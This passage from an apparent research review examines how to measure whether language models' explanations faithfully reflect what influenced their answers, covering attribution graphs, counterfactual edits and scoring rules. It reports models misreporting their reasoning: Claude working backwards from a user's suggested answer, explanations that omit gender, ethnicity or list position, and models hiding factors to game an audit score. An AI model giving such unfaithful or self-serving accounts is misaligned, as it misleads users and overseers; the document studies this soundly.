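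The remaining 12% does not belong to the other features either. In a separate test, the researchers blanked out everything at the answer's position in one layer except the shared features. These alone restored 105% of the answer's probability on average, while random sets of the same size restored 45%. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, the figures were 108% and 92%. The random sets there must have overlapped heavily with the shared features, since 71% of the features active in the direct run were shared. Even so, the percentages cannot be parts of one whole when different sets can each restore most of an answer.

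Effects at different layers can't be added together either. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, removing the shared features at a single layer lowered the answer's probability by 0.92 on average. Two such effects would add to 1.84, but a probability cannot fall by more than 1. The effects overlap because each layer passes on much of what it received.

### Tracing a user's suggested answer

An attribution graph avoids some of this double counting by tracing how each feature contributes to later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic build one. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the model's blocks of neurons and approximates their outputs using sparse features. For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. They also add "error nodes" that correct the replacement's errors,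 so that its output matches the original model's exactly.

With attention frozen, the input to each feature *t* is a plain sum over the earlier nodes *s*:

input to t = Σ_s a_s · w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the strength of node *s* and w_{s→t} is the weight of its connection to *t*. The contributions to any one feature therefore add up exactly, as a division into shares requires. But this is because the researchers have frozen the parts of the model that would otherwise make the contributions interact.

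Ameisen and colleagues score a node's influence on the answer over all paths by taking the absolute value of each contribution, scaling the inputs to every node to sum to 1, and multiplying along the paths. A path that works against the answer therefore counts the same as one that supports it. If the user's remark made the answer "pull factors" more likely and the model's knowledge made it less likely, both would appear as positive influences.

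In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study the effect of a cue. In their prompt, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, for the result of a calculation that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model cannot compute this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

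The graph for that step runs from the user's "4", through features for dividing by 5, to a feature for 4/5 = 0.8 and then to the output. So the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer, while its text presented 0.8 as a step towards that answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" in the original model, its response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new one. On a comparison problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64, the model gave the right answer whatever the user suggested.

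This is unusually good evidence about how a cue changed a piece of reasoning. It identifies a mechanism that the disclosure test would miss and that transplanting the whole chain could measure but not explain. But it does not produce a share. Lindsey and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their original strength, which is a stronger change than removing them, and used the results to confirm the direction of the effects. They also started with a clear guess about what they would find.

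### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes show how much of the computation a graph fails to explain. Researchers summarise this with two scores:

- The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that comes from something other than error nodes, averaged over nodes according to their influence on the answer.
- The replacement score is the fraction of the influence from prompt to answer that passes through no error node at all.

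*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) averaged both scores over 100 prompts for several recent transcoders. Completeness was about 0.89 to 0.90 and replacement was between 0.58 and 0.62, so about a tenth of the input to the important nodes was unexplained, as was about 40% of the influence along complete paths. The second figure is larger because gaps accumulate. If a tenth of the input is unexplained at each step, only 73% of the influence is free of errors after three steps. The replacement score is more relevant for tracing a user's remark to an answer, because that requires complete paths.

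Researchers prune the graphs before people read them, so the graphs leave out more. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the default pruning cut a graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. Without error nodes or frozen attention, their largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still puts the figure for this kind of replacement at about 50%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that removing one type of error node severely disrupts the model, so the part that researchers can interpret depends on error nodes that they can't interpret.

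The graphs show what information attention moved, but not why the model attended to it. For cues, this is the most important omission, and neither score reflects it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their graph does not show why Claude used the user's answer at all.

Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)" but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. On the migration question, the user's remark might affect the answer mainly by directing the model's attention to the second option. A graph could then attribute the answer almost entirely to that option's tokens and give the remark hardly any share, even though deleting the remark would change the answer.

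Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another, as estimated from the graph, and the effect of removing the first feature. But when they made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the sizes of the effects diverged badly over several layers, while their directions diverged much less. Shares depend on sizes, so a graph is better evidence that a route exists than of how much influence passed along it.

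### Several routes to one answer

Models often reach an answer by more than one route at once. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Subhabrata Dutta and colleagues as early evidence. Dutta and colleagues found attention components that carried out the subtasks described in a chain of thought, but the final answer often drew on the original question as well as on the chain. An internal computation that matches the written reasoning can therefore run alongside another that bypasses it.

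Lindsey and colleagues traced such routes for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". One route went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another went straight from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the two-step route could determine the answer, but not how much the direct route had contributed to "Austin".

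Another of their examples shows how poorly a route's weight can predict the result of blocking it. They studied a model that other researchers had trained to get high scores from a flawed scoring system, which among other things rewarded chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the features representing the scoring system's biases contributed only weakly, less than several other routes. Yet suppressing those features changed the answer to "vegetables". A weak contribution can decide an answer when the alternatives are close, and the suppression was again stronger than simple removal.

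### When the intervention changes the route

Removing a component can also cause others to compensate. Kang and colleagues describe earlier studies in which backup components became active after researchers disabled the usual ones, so the output hardly changed. Suppose a component contributes 0.30 to the probability of B, and a backup that was inactive in the original run restores 0.25 when the component is removed. The measured effect is then only 0.05. Unlike a redundant cause, the backup contributed nothing to the original answer. Patching can cause the opposite error by activating a route that the model was not using, which makes an unimportant component look influential.

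Kang and colleagues at Brown University tested whether editing a chain of thought has this kind of side effect. They gave the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B sums of two three-digit numbers, with 256 chains in a fixed format. To add 111 and 435, for example, the chain adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. If the experimenters change 511 to 611 just before the second addition, a model that relies on this number should write 641 next.

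The model followed the edit 39.3% of the time, averaged over the tested steps. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original answer about half the time. When it could continue freely after an edit, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 continuations that the researchers labelled by hand.

They then asked whether the model had stopped relying on the number because it was wrong. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other sums and imposed them on the edited chains at the second addition:

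| Attention during the edited step | Model followed the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to respond to the edit | 21.1% |
| Frozen to patterns from unedited chains | 73.3% |
| Frozen to patterns from edited chains | 14.7% |

The last row is the control. Freezing attention did not by itself make the model follow the edit, so the effect must have come from the content of the attention patterns. With its usual attention, the model relied heavily on the number in the chain, but after an edit its attention shifted and it mostly gave the original result.

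Editing only the text suggests that this step had little influence on the next, while freezing attention suggests that it had a lot. The 21.1% figure can be used to predict what happens if someone changes the number. The 73.3% figure is probably closer to how much the model relied on the number when nobody had changed it, but it was measured while the model could not respond to an error as it normally would. Low scores in other studies that alter numbers in a chain, such as Zhao and colleagues', may partly reflect the same shift.

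This effect may be unusually large. Kang and colleagues chose an easy task that the model might solve without writing anything down, and most of the other steps showed the pattern less strongly. They did not test whether a suggested answer or an option's position causes similar shifts.

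## Does the model's own account give each influence its due weight?

Researchers can estimate what influenced an answer by changing the prompt, the chain of thought or the model's internal activity, but most users see only the model's own explanation. A graded test of that explanation compares how much each influence changed the answer with how much weight the explanation gives it. The more closely the two match across all the influences, the more faithful the explanation is.

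*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man (candidate A) and a 26-year-old woman (candidate B), each with a couple of good qualities. Over 100 runs, GPT-3.5 preferred the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in 85% of runs, age in 62% and gender in none. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model preferred candidate A, now a woman, 70% of the time, and it still never cited gender. One of the new explanations credited her age and experience, although candidate A was 54 in both versions.

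Gender alone therefore raised candidate A's chances from 26% to 70%, while the explanations gave it no weight at all.

### From edited questions to a score

To fill in both lists for every driver, Matton and colleagues use a second model, GPT-4o, as an assistant. It lists the concepts in a question (the candidates' ages, for example) and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under study then answers each version 50 times. A concept's effect is the average KL divergence between the answers to the edited and original questions:

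effect(C) = average over edits of D( P(answer | edited question) ‖ P(answer | original question) )

For gender in the nursing example, this comes to 0.42. The second list comes from the explanations, which GPT-4o reads:

citation rate(C) = average over the original and edited questions of P(explanation implies that C influenced the answer)

The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between the size of each concept's effect on the answer and how often the explanations cite that concept. The score is 1 if the citation rate rises in a straight line with the effect, and negative if the explanations tend to cite the concepts that mattered least.

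A question may have only three or four concepts, so its correlation is very noisy. Matton and colleagues therefore fit one statistical model to the whole data set. It assumes that concepts of the same kind, such as social identity, have effects of similar size, though possibly in different directions. A second model makes a similar assumption about the correlations. Pooling the questions this way makes the estimates less noisy, but each question's score partly reflects the other questions.

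One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a library's bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measuring while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to choose which of them is "generally incompetent" or answer that it can't tell.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: cited |
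|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

GPT-4o's explanations cited what the men were doing every time, but the men's wealth had a far larger effect on its answers. Bias explains only part of this effect. When the question mentioned wealth, GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the question no longer mentioned wealth, it often chose the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model decline when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations hide this. Both GPT models also showed some bias in an unexpected direction, choosing the man asking for help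 more often when he was the rich one.

The table's printed figures for GPT-4o give a correlation of −0.50 on their own, which pooling moved to −0.34. For Claude, all three effects are the same to two decimal places, so the question alone provides almost no information about whether the lists agree. Claude's score of 0.45 has an uncertainty range from −0.18 to 1.00.

Over 30 questions about social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. Over 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest both times, but the ranking is weak evidence because the ranges overlap so much (on social bias, 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o). The individual patterns are more useful. In one medical case, about a cheerleader who has collapsed and refuses food and fluids, her mental state on arrival had the largest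 effect on Claude's answer (0.32). Claude never cited it, but always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

That result depends on the edit changing only her mental state. The exam question says in one sentence that she is alert and anorexic, and an edit that changed both would exaggerate the effect of her mental state. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's edits sometimes contain errors and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. The method also changes one concept at a time, so an explanation that correctly cited two redundant symptoms would look unfaithful.

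### Why this hotel?

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had enough data to do without pooling of this kind. They asked twelve models to recommend one of five fictional hotels and give a short reason. A factorial-style design set each hotel's features and its place in the list at random, and each model saw 3,024 such lists. Baig and colleagues estimated how far each feature changed a hotel's chance of being chosen, took the gap between its best and worst levels, and divided by the sum of all the gaps:

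| Feature | Gap between best and worst level, in points | Share of measured importance |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating | 31.7 | 35.7% |
| Price | 30.0 | 33.8% |
| Eco-certification | 11.6 | 13.1% |
| Number of reviews | 8.3 | 9.4% |
| Place in the list | 3.7 | 4.1% |
| Chain or independent | 1.8 | 2.0% |
| Date of latest review | 1.6 | 1.7% |
| Management replies to reviews | 0.1 | 0.1% |

They then used a list of keywords to count how often the models' reasons mentioned each feature. For every model, the features that mattered more tended to come up more often, with rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.85. But at most 0.7% of reasons mentioned a hotel's place in the list, even though being listed first was worth as much, on average, as a price cut of about $12 a night. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, being listed first raised a hotel's chances by about 26 points, almost as much as the best guest rating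 did for the average model.

The rank correlation can easily be high even when a model's reasons leave out a feature that influenced its answer. Suppose the reasons ranked every other feature in the measured order but never mentioned place in the list, which therefore dropped from fifth to last. The rank correlation would still be 0.86. Anyone using these scores to look for hidden cues would miss place in the list, the only cue in the experiment that had nothing to do with the hotels.

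The models also overstated the importance of brand. One mentioned it in 55% of its reasons, although brand accounted for only 2.0% of measured importance. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the 2.0% is an average over all twelve models. If some preferred chains and others avoided them, their effects would partly cancel, so brand may have influenced that model's choices more than the average suggests. The effect of brand also depended on the traveller, as the models penalised chains for a couple who wanted a sustainable hotel but not for a business traveller.

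All the shares depend on the levels the experimenters chose. Prices ran from $129 to $249, and a wider range would probably have given price a larger share without any change in the models.

A similar audit of doctor recommendations, *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), found a more troubling omission. The doctor's gender accounted for 3.0% of measured importance and ethnicity for 3.5%, but each appeared in at most 0.03% of the 21,143 reasons, so someone who relied on the reasons alone would have missed the demographic effects. Position in the list accounted for 8.2% of importance and appeared in at most 4% of the reasons.

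Both audits compare averages, so they don't show whether the reason given for a particular recommendation was right. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) comes closer by fitting a logistic regression to a model's choices between two options and calculating how far each attribute pushed each choice towards one or the other. The paper treats the attribute that pushed hardest towards the predicted option as the driver of that choice. If the regression predicts the wrong option, though, the driver it identifies is a reason for the option the model didn't choose.

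### A mention is not a size

Citation rates measure how often a model's explanations mention a factor, not how much weight they give it. If a model wrote in every explanation that skills decided the matter and age made a slight difference, skills and age would both have a citation rate of 100%.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found cases where mentions and effects had almost nothing to do with each other. Their models had to pick the better of two answers to a factual question, or the better of two stories, and give a reason. The experimenters attached invented labels to the two texts, for example that one author was educated and the other uneducated, and then swapped the labels. The shift is the resulting change in how often the model picked the first text, over 100 pairs:

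| Judge | Task | Label | Shift, in points | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Black or White author | −3 | 46% |

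The date of a factual answer influenced GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B about equally, but only Qwen3-235B mentioned it. Qwen3-235B also mentioned the author's ethnicity in nearly half its reasons, although ethnicity had almost no net effect on its choices. A disclosure test would count those mentions as openness about an influence that hardly existed.

The shift in that last row is a net figure, so if ethnicity changed about as many choices in one direction as in the other, the shift would be close to zero even though the label had mattered. Some of the mentions may also have been denials, such as a remark that the author's background is irrelevant, which a count of mentions would wrongly include as admissions.

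### What a correlation leaves out

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) proposed correlating effects with mentions before Matton and colleagues did, for a simpler experiment that inserts a single word into a question. The method correlates the total probability that the word moves from some answers to others with whether the explanation mentions the word.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 75 models. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B had to decide whether a description of an older man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. Changing "building" to "greyish building" elsewhere in the description raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 93.8%. The model's explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the word "greyish".

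An older score counted how many of the words that changed an answer appeared in the explanation. A model could get a perfect score by always repeating the whole question. Siegel and colleagues prove that this strategy scores zero on a correlation-based measure, because an explanation that mentions every word gives no information about which words mattered.

But the correlation also depends on how often the inserted words change the answer. Suppose a model mentions 90% of the words that change its answer and 10% of those that don't. If half of the inserted words change the answer, the correlation between mentions and changes is 0.80. If one word changes the answer for every hundred that don't, the correlation is 0.26, although the model's explanations are equally good in both cases. The second case is realistic, since only 1.4% of the insertions changed Qwen's answer on one data set. When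 changes are this rare, shorter explanations also tend to get a higher correlation, because nearly every extra word a model mentions made no difference to its answer.

When answers rarely change, pass-or-fail scores are distorted in the opposite direction and come out too high. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) counts an example as a failure only if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the edit. With answers changing in 1.4% of cases, a model that never mentioned any edit would score 98.6%.

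Siegel and colleagues instead ask for explanations of five different lengths and measure how well the mentions separate the words that changed the answer from those that didn't. The result runs from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 and doesn't depend on how often the answer changes. Larger models within a family scored higher. However, this measure goes back to recording only whether each word changed the answer, not how much influence it had.

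A correlation also ignores the scale of the two lists it compares, a weakness that matters more for shares. On the migration question, suppose that the user's remark, the option's position and the plausibility of "pull factors" really accounted for 60%, 30% and 10% of the effect, and that the model reported 36%, 33% and 31%. The reported figures would have a correlation of 1 with the true ones, even though they make the three causes look nearly equal.

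### Asking for the weights

A model's stated reasons can also be accurate even if its account doesn't draw on how it reached its answer. Anyone could guess that ratings and prices matter when choosing a hotel, so a model could do fairly well in Baig and colleagues' comparison by describing what travellers usually care about.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) removed this possibility by giving the models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters who each make one kind of decision, such as Macbeth, who is buying a flat. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as ceiling height or floor area. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character that followed those weights. The weights never appeared in the training data, and a character was as likely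 to want low ceilings as high ones.

From 5,000 new choices, Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights that the trained models used. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common-sense guessing cannot explain the trained models' results.

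A second round of training, on examples of correct reports for half of the characters, raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports of preferences that the experimenters had not trained into the models, raising GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. The highest recorded correlation for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

This is the most encouraging evidence that models can report how much each influence matters, but it may show less about sizes than the correlations suggest. Because the weights can be positive or negative, a model can achieve a fairly high correlation by getting only their directions right. If the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, reporting +50 for every positive weight and −50 for every negative one gives a correlation of 0.87. A model that used only these two values and got the direction right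 81% of the time would score 0.54, and at 93% it would score about 0.74 (assuming its mistakes fell equally on large and small weights). The models' reports may also reflect the sizes of the weights. Correlating only the sizes, without the signs, would be a better test of this.

Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that the models found the weights by introspection. Training a model to choose in a certain way may also teach it to describe itself that way. A model that can report its weights when asked may still leave them out of its ordinary explanations.

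### Scoring the numbers

If a model states a number for each influence, a score can compare sizes directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked five models to rate each factor in a question from 0 to 1. They then replaced or removed one factor at a time, usually with three variations, and recorded the fraction of edits that changed the answer. With *m* factors, reported ratings *pⱼ* and measured fractions *dⱼ*, the score is

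score = 1 − (1/m) Σⱼ (pⱼ − dⱼ)²

In one example, Helen does badly on the mathematics part of a job interview and John does well. Asked who is good at mathematics, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John". Its answer changed when the experimenters altered the candidates' identities, their qualifications or the framing of the question, but not when they altered the candidates' behaviour or the setting. The model had rated identity and qualifications 0, framing 0.1, the setting 0.7 and behaviour 1, and its score was 0.14.

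The average scores were 0.965 on school mathematics, 0.783 on questions about several paragraphs of text, 0.709 on social bias and 0.458 on yes-or-no questions that came with a list of facts. An uninformative report that rated every factor 0.5 would always score at least 0.75, because no rating could be wrong by more than 0.5. The models' reports scored below 0.75 on social bias and on the yes-or-no questions.

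Some of the low scores probably come from flaws in the measurement. In one case Zhang and colleagues describe, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied that the answer was not in the text. It rated one of the ten paragraphs 1 and the rest 0, but its answer "changed" whichever paragraph they edited. They interpret this as the model being mistaken about what its answer depends on. But they compared answers by exact wording and used a different, shorter prompt for the edited questions, so the model may have just phrased "not in the text" differently each time.

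Ratings between 0 and 1 scored better than yes-or-no reports, especially for factors with an intermediate influence. This is partly due to the scoring method. If half of the edits to a factor change the answer, a report of 0.5 loses nothing, while "yes" and "no" both lose 0.25. But poorly chosen ratings could have scored worse than yes or no, so the result also shows that the models made some use of the intermediate ratings.

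### Checking only what the model admits

Testing every factor takes a lot of work, so an auditor might check mainly the ones that the model rates as important. Zhang and colleagues show that this rewards under-reporting. Suppose two factors each change the answer in half of all possible edits, and the model correctly rates both 0.5. With three edits per factor, the auditor can't measure exactly 0.5, so the model loses 0.083 on average for each factor checked, purely from sampling error. If the model rates both factors 0, the auditor checks neither and the model loses nothing.

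Giving the model a bonus for each factor it reports reverses the problem, because the model then gains by reporting factors that had no influence. A better solution is to choose at least some of the checks without looking at the report. In a simulation, a program that maximised its expected score reported that 36.9% of factors had zero influence, to avoid checks, when the auditor used its ratings to decide what to check. When the checks didn't depend on the ratings, it reported every factor truthfully. When only 10% of the checks were chosen independently of the ratings, about 98% of its reports were truthful.

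Real models mostly did not work out on their own that hiding factors could raise their score. When Zhang and colleagues showed them the expected reward for each possible report, they chose to hide factors under the first rule and to be truthful under the second, but they adapted much less when they saw only a description of the rule. The danger is therefore greatest if developers train models on such a score, since training could reinforce hiding factors even if the models never reason about it.

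Likewise, a human auditor who tests only the reasons cited in the nursing explanations would test skills and age but not gender.

### Comparing attributions

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, avoid interpreting the explanation altogether. Their measure, CC-SHAP, estimates a Shapley value for each token of the question twice, once for its contribution to the answer and once for its contribution to the text of the explanation. They scale each set of values so that the sizes sum to 1:

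rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

For the explanation, CC-SHAP does this for every token the model writes and averages the results. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Average scores for eleven open models ranged from −0.21 to 0.35 across three sets of questions, so the question usually influenced the explanations quite differently from the answers. Models trained to chat often scored higher than their base versions. For example, the base version of Mistral-7B scored −0.08 on one task, and the chat version scored 0.18. But GPT-2 had the highest score, on a task where its accuracy was no better than guessing.

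CC-SHAP needs no keyword list or judge, and it keeps the direction of each contribution. But its score can stay fairly high even when the explanation neglects a cue. Suppose the user's remark supplies 60% of the contribution to the answer "pull factors" and the rest of the question supplies 40%, but the remark supplies only 10% of the contribution to the explanation and the rest supplies 90%. The similarity is still 0.64, although the remark's share for the explanation is a sixth of its share for the answer.

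CC-SHAP also doesn't account for what the explanation means. If the model writes "I did not rely on your suggestion", those words depend heavily on the suggestion, so CC-SHAP would count this as agreement between answer and explanation even though the denial is false. A model might also admit in one short sentence that it followed the user and then write three paragraphs about migration, in which case the admission would barely affect the average over all the tokens.

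Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP and all the tests they compare it with measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because a model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate processes that happen to agree. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the same objection to Matton and colleagues' method, since an explanation could cite the right causes without drawing on the computation that produced the answer.

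How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A nurse turned down for a job would benefit from an accurate statement that gender mattered, however the model produced that statement. But if the model has only learned what to report about familiar kinds of decision, its accuracy on those is weak evidence of its accuracy on untested ones.

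## When is a graded estimate better than a verdict?

A disclosure test and a graded estimate lead to much the same conclusion when the model doesn't mention a large influence. They differ more when an influence is very small, when the model mentions something that made no difference, or when it admits an influence but understates it. The table applies both methods to four versions of the migration example, with invented effects. In each version, the user suggests "pull factors" and the model answers B.

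| What the chain of thought does | Suggestion's effect | Disclosure test | Easy mistake with the verdict | Easy mistake with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the suggestion | 0 | Pass, if the test covers the case at all | Taking the mention as evidence of influence | Calling the suggestion harmless when another cue made it redundant |
| Leaves it out | 0.03 | Fail, if the answer switched | Treating it like a dominant influence | Ignoring it because the average is small |
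| Leaves it out | 0.80 | Fail | Not seeing how serious the failure is | Paying for precision that changes no decision |
| Calls it a minor consideration | 0.60 | Pass | Accepting the model's account | Reading an exact weight into a word like "minor" |

### Mentions without influence

Disclosure tests usually keep only the answers that switched when a cue was added, so they leave out most cases where the cue had no effect. Those cases matter when reading chains of thought for hidden influences. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave eleven models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong options. With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. When they were instructed to look for hints and report any they noticed, the rate rose to 100%. But in 220 trials with no hint, models given the same instruction still appeared to report one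 68.2% of the time.

Both of the higher figures are probably inflated, because Mehta searched the replies for words such as "hint" and "notice", so "I notice no hints" would count as a report. The instruction also made the models follow the hints more often, by 23.7 percentage points, which a developer who looked only at disclosure would have missed, judging the instruction a complete success.

Noticing a cue is also different from relying on it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) measures the two separately, by asking models to identify a cue and by changing that cue to see how far their judgements move. One such cue is whether speakers who agree made independent observations or all repeated one source. Models that could identify a cue like this did not necessarily rely on it to a matching degree.

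### Small effects that nobody mentions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that seven models didn't mention when deciding on job applications, loans and university admissions. They changed one attribute at a time, in up to 2,500 inputs, and counted how often the decision changed in each direction. They found 52 effects of attributes that the models seldom gave as a reason. These effects averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0.

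One of the largest effects was in Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. It approved loans 6 percentage points more often when the application described the applicant as belonging to an ethnic minority, and it cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application called him Caucasian, the model found the income implausible for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When the application called him African American, the model praised his strong income and approved the loan.

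A disclosure test would fail that chain of thought, just as it would fail one that hides a cue strong enough to change nearly every answer. The 6-point figure shows how much weaker this influence is, but it can also mislead because it is an average over all applicants. Most of them would probably have received the same decision either way, so the effect on borderline applicants could be much larger.

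The model also answered each version only once, and its decisions vary from run to run, so the pair alone doesn't show that ethnicity had an effect. Only the imbalance over many pairs shows that.

### Large effects, hidden or played down

A verdict works best when an unmentioned cue dominates the answer, because a developer will rarely act differently if the effect is 0.85 rather than 0.75.

Graded measures can still show what the reasoning contributed. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-1.7B to judge anecdotes in which most people thought the author was in the wrong. A cue suggesting that the author was not in the wrong raised the model's agreement with that view from 37% to 95%. The researchers reran the model from every step of its reasoning to see whether any step changed the probability of its final answer by more than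 10 percentage points. Such a step appeared in 58% of the reasoning chains without the cue and 15% of those with it. In most cases the cue had apparently determined the answer before the reasoning began, so even a step that openly mentioned the cue would have changed little.

The hardest case for a disclosure test is a model that mentions an influence and dismisses it. The same denial could pass one test and fail another. Arcuschin and colleagues count "not a factor" as a disclosure, but Zaman and Srivastava, in their study of hints, instruct the judge not to count a chain of thought in which the model says it would have chosen the suggested option anyway.

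Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics and sometimes called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Because it mentioned so many attributes, Arcuschin and colleagues' method filtered out 87% of the candidate attributes in the admissions task. They acknowledge that the underlying biases may still exist. A graded comparison would measure those attributes too, and could find that one had a large effect even though the model called it irrelevant. A milder understatement, such as saying that an attribute mattered "slightly", is harder to score because the word has no agreed value. The experimenter would have to ask the model for a number.

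### Checking measures against planted causes

A graded estimate is better than a verdict only if it is reasonably accurate, which is hard to check because nobody knows the true causes of most answers. Researchers can test a measure by planting a cause in a model and checking whether the measure detects it.

Arcuschin and colleagues used Gemma-3-27B's system prompt to bias it for or against 20 attributes, and told it either to hide the bias or to state it. Their method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, identified the direction of each correctly, and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. This confirms that the method can detect a bias, but not that it measures its size accurately. The planted biases may also have been stronger than natural ones, and so easier to find.

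Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested seven measures of faithfulness by changing facts that a model relies on. One version of the model takes Rihanna to be a researcher, and another takes her to be a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first version, and "Rihanna is a lawyer" is unfaithful. A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score:

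diagnosticity = (1/|Z|) Σ 1[ F(faithful) > F(unfaithful) ]

*F* is the measure's score, *Z* is the set of pairs, and 1[…] equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Random scores would give 0.5.

Four of the measures alter the chain of thought and check how the answer responds. Zaman and Srivastava ran these both as pass-or-fail tests and as graded measures of how far the answer's probability moved. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on four tasks:

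| Change to the chain | Pass-or-fail, average | Graded, average | Graded, lowest and highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.47, 0.75 |
| Replace it with filler | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.43, 0.82 |
| Add a mistake | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.44, 0.58 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.51, 0.61 |

The graded versions scored higher in every comparison, but the scoring formula exaggerates the gap because it gives no credit for ties, and a pass-or-fail test often gives both explanations the same label. Labels assigned by tossing a coin would score only 0.25. Ties are still a weakness, because they mean the test can't tell the two explanations apart. But the graded versions chose correctly only slightly more often than guessing would.

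Paraphrasing was the only measure to score above 0.5 on every task with both main models, but three of its eight scores were too close to 0.5 to rule out chance. The graded filler test scored 0.82 on fact-checking with Qwen but 0.28 with Gemma-2-9B, where it usually rated the wrong explanation higher. Some of these failures may come from the edits. Zaman and Srivastava mostly "edited" a model by stating the new fact in its prompt, and on the analogy task the supposedly faithful explanation was the more probable of the two less than half the time.

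The benchmark also tests only whether a measure ranks two explanations in the right order. A measure could rank every pair correctly and still estimate a cue's share at 20% when the true share was 60%.

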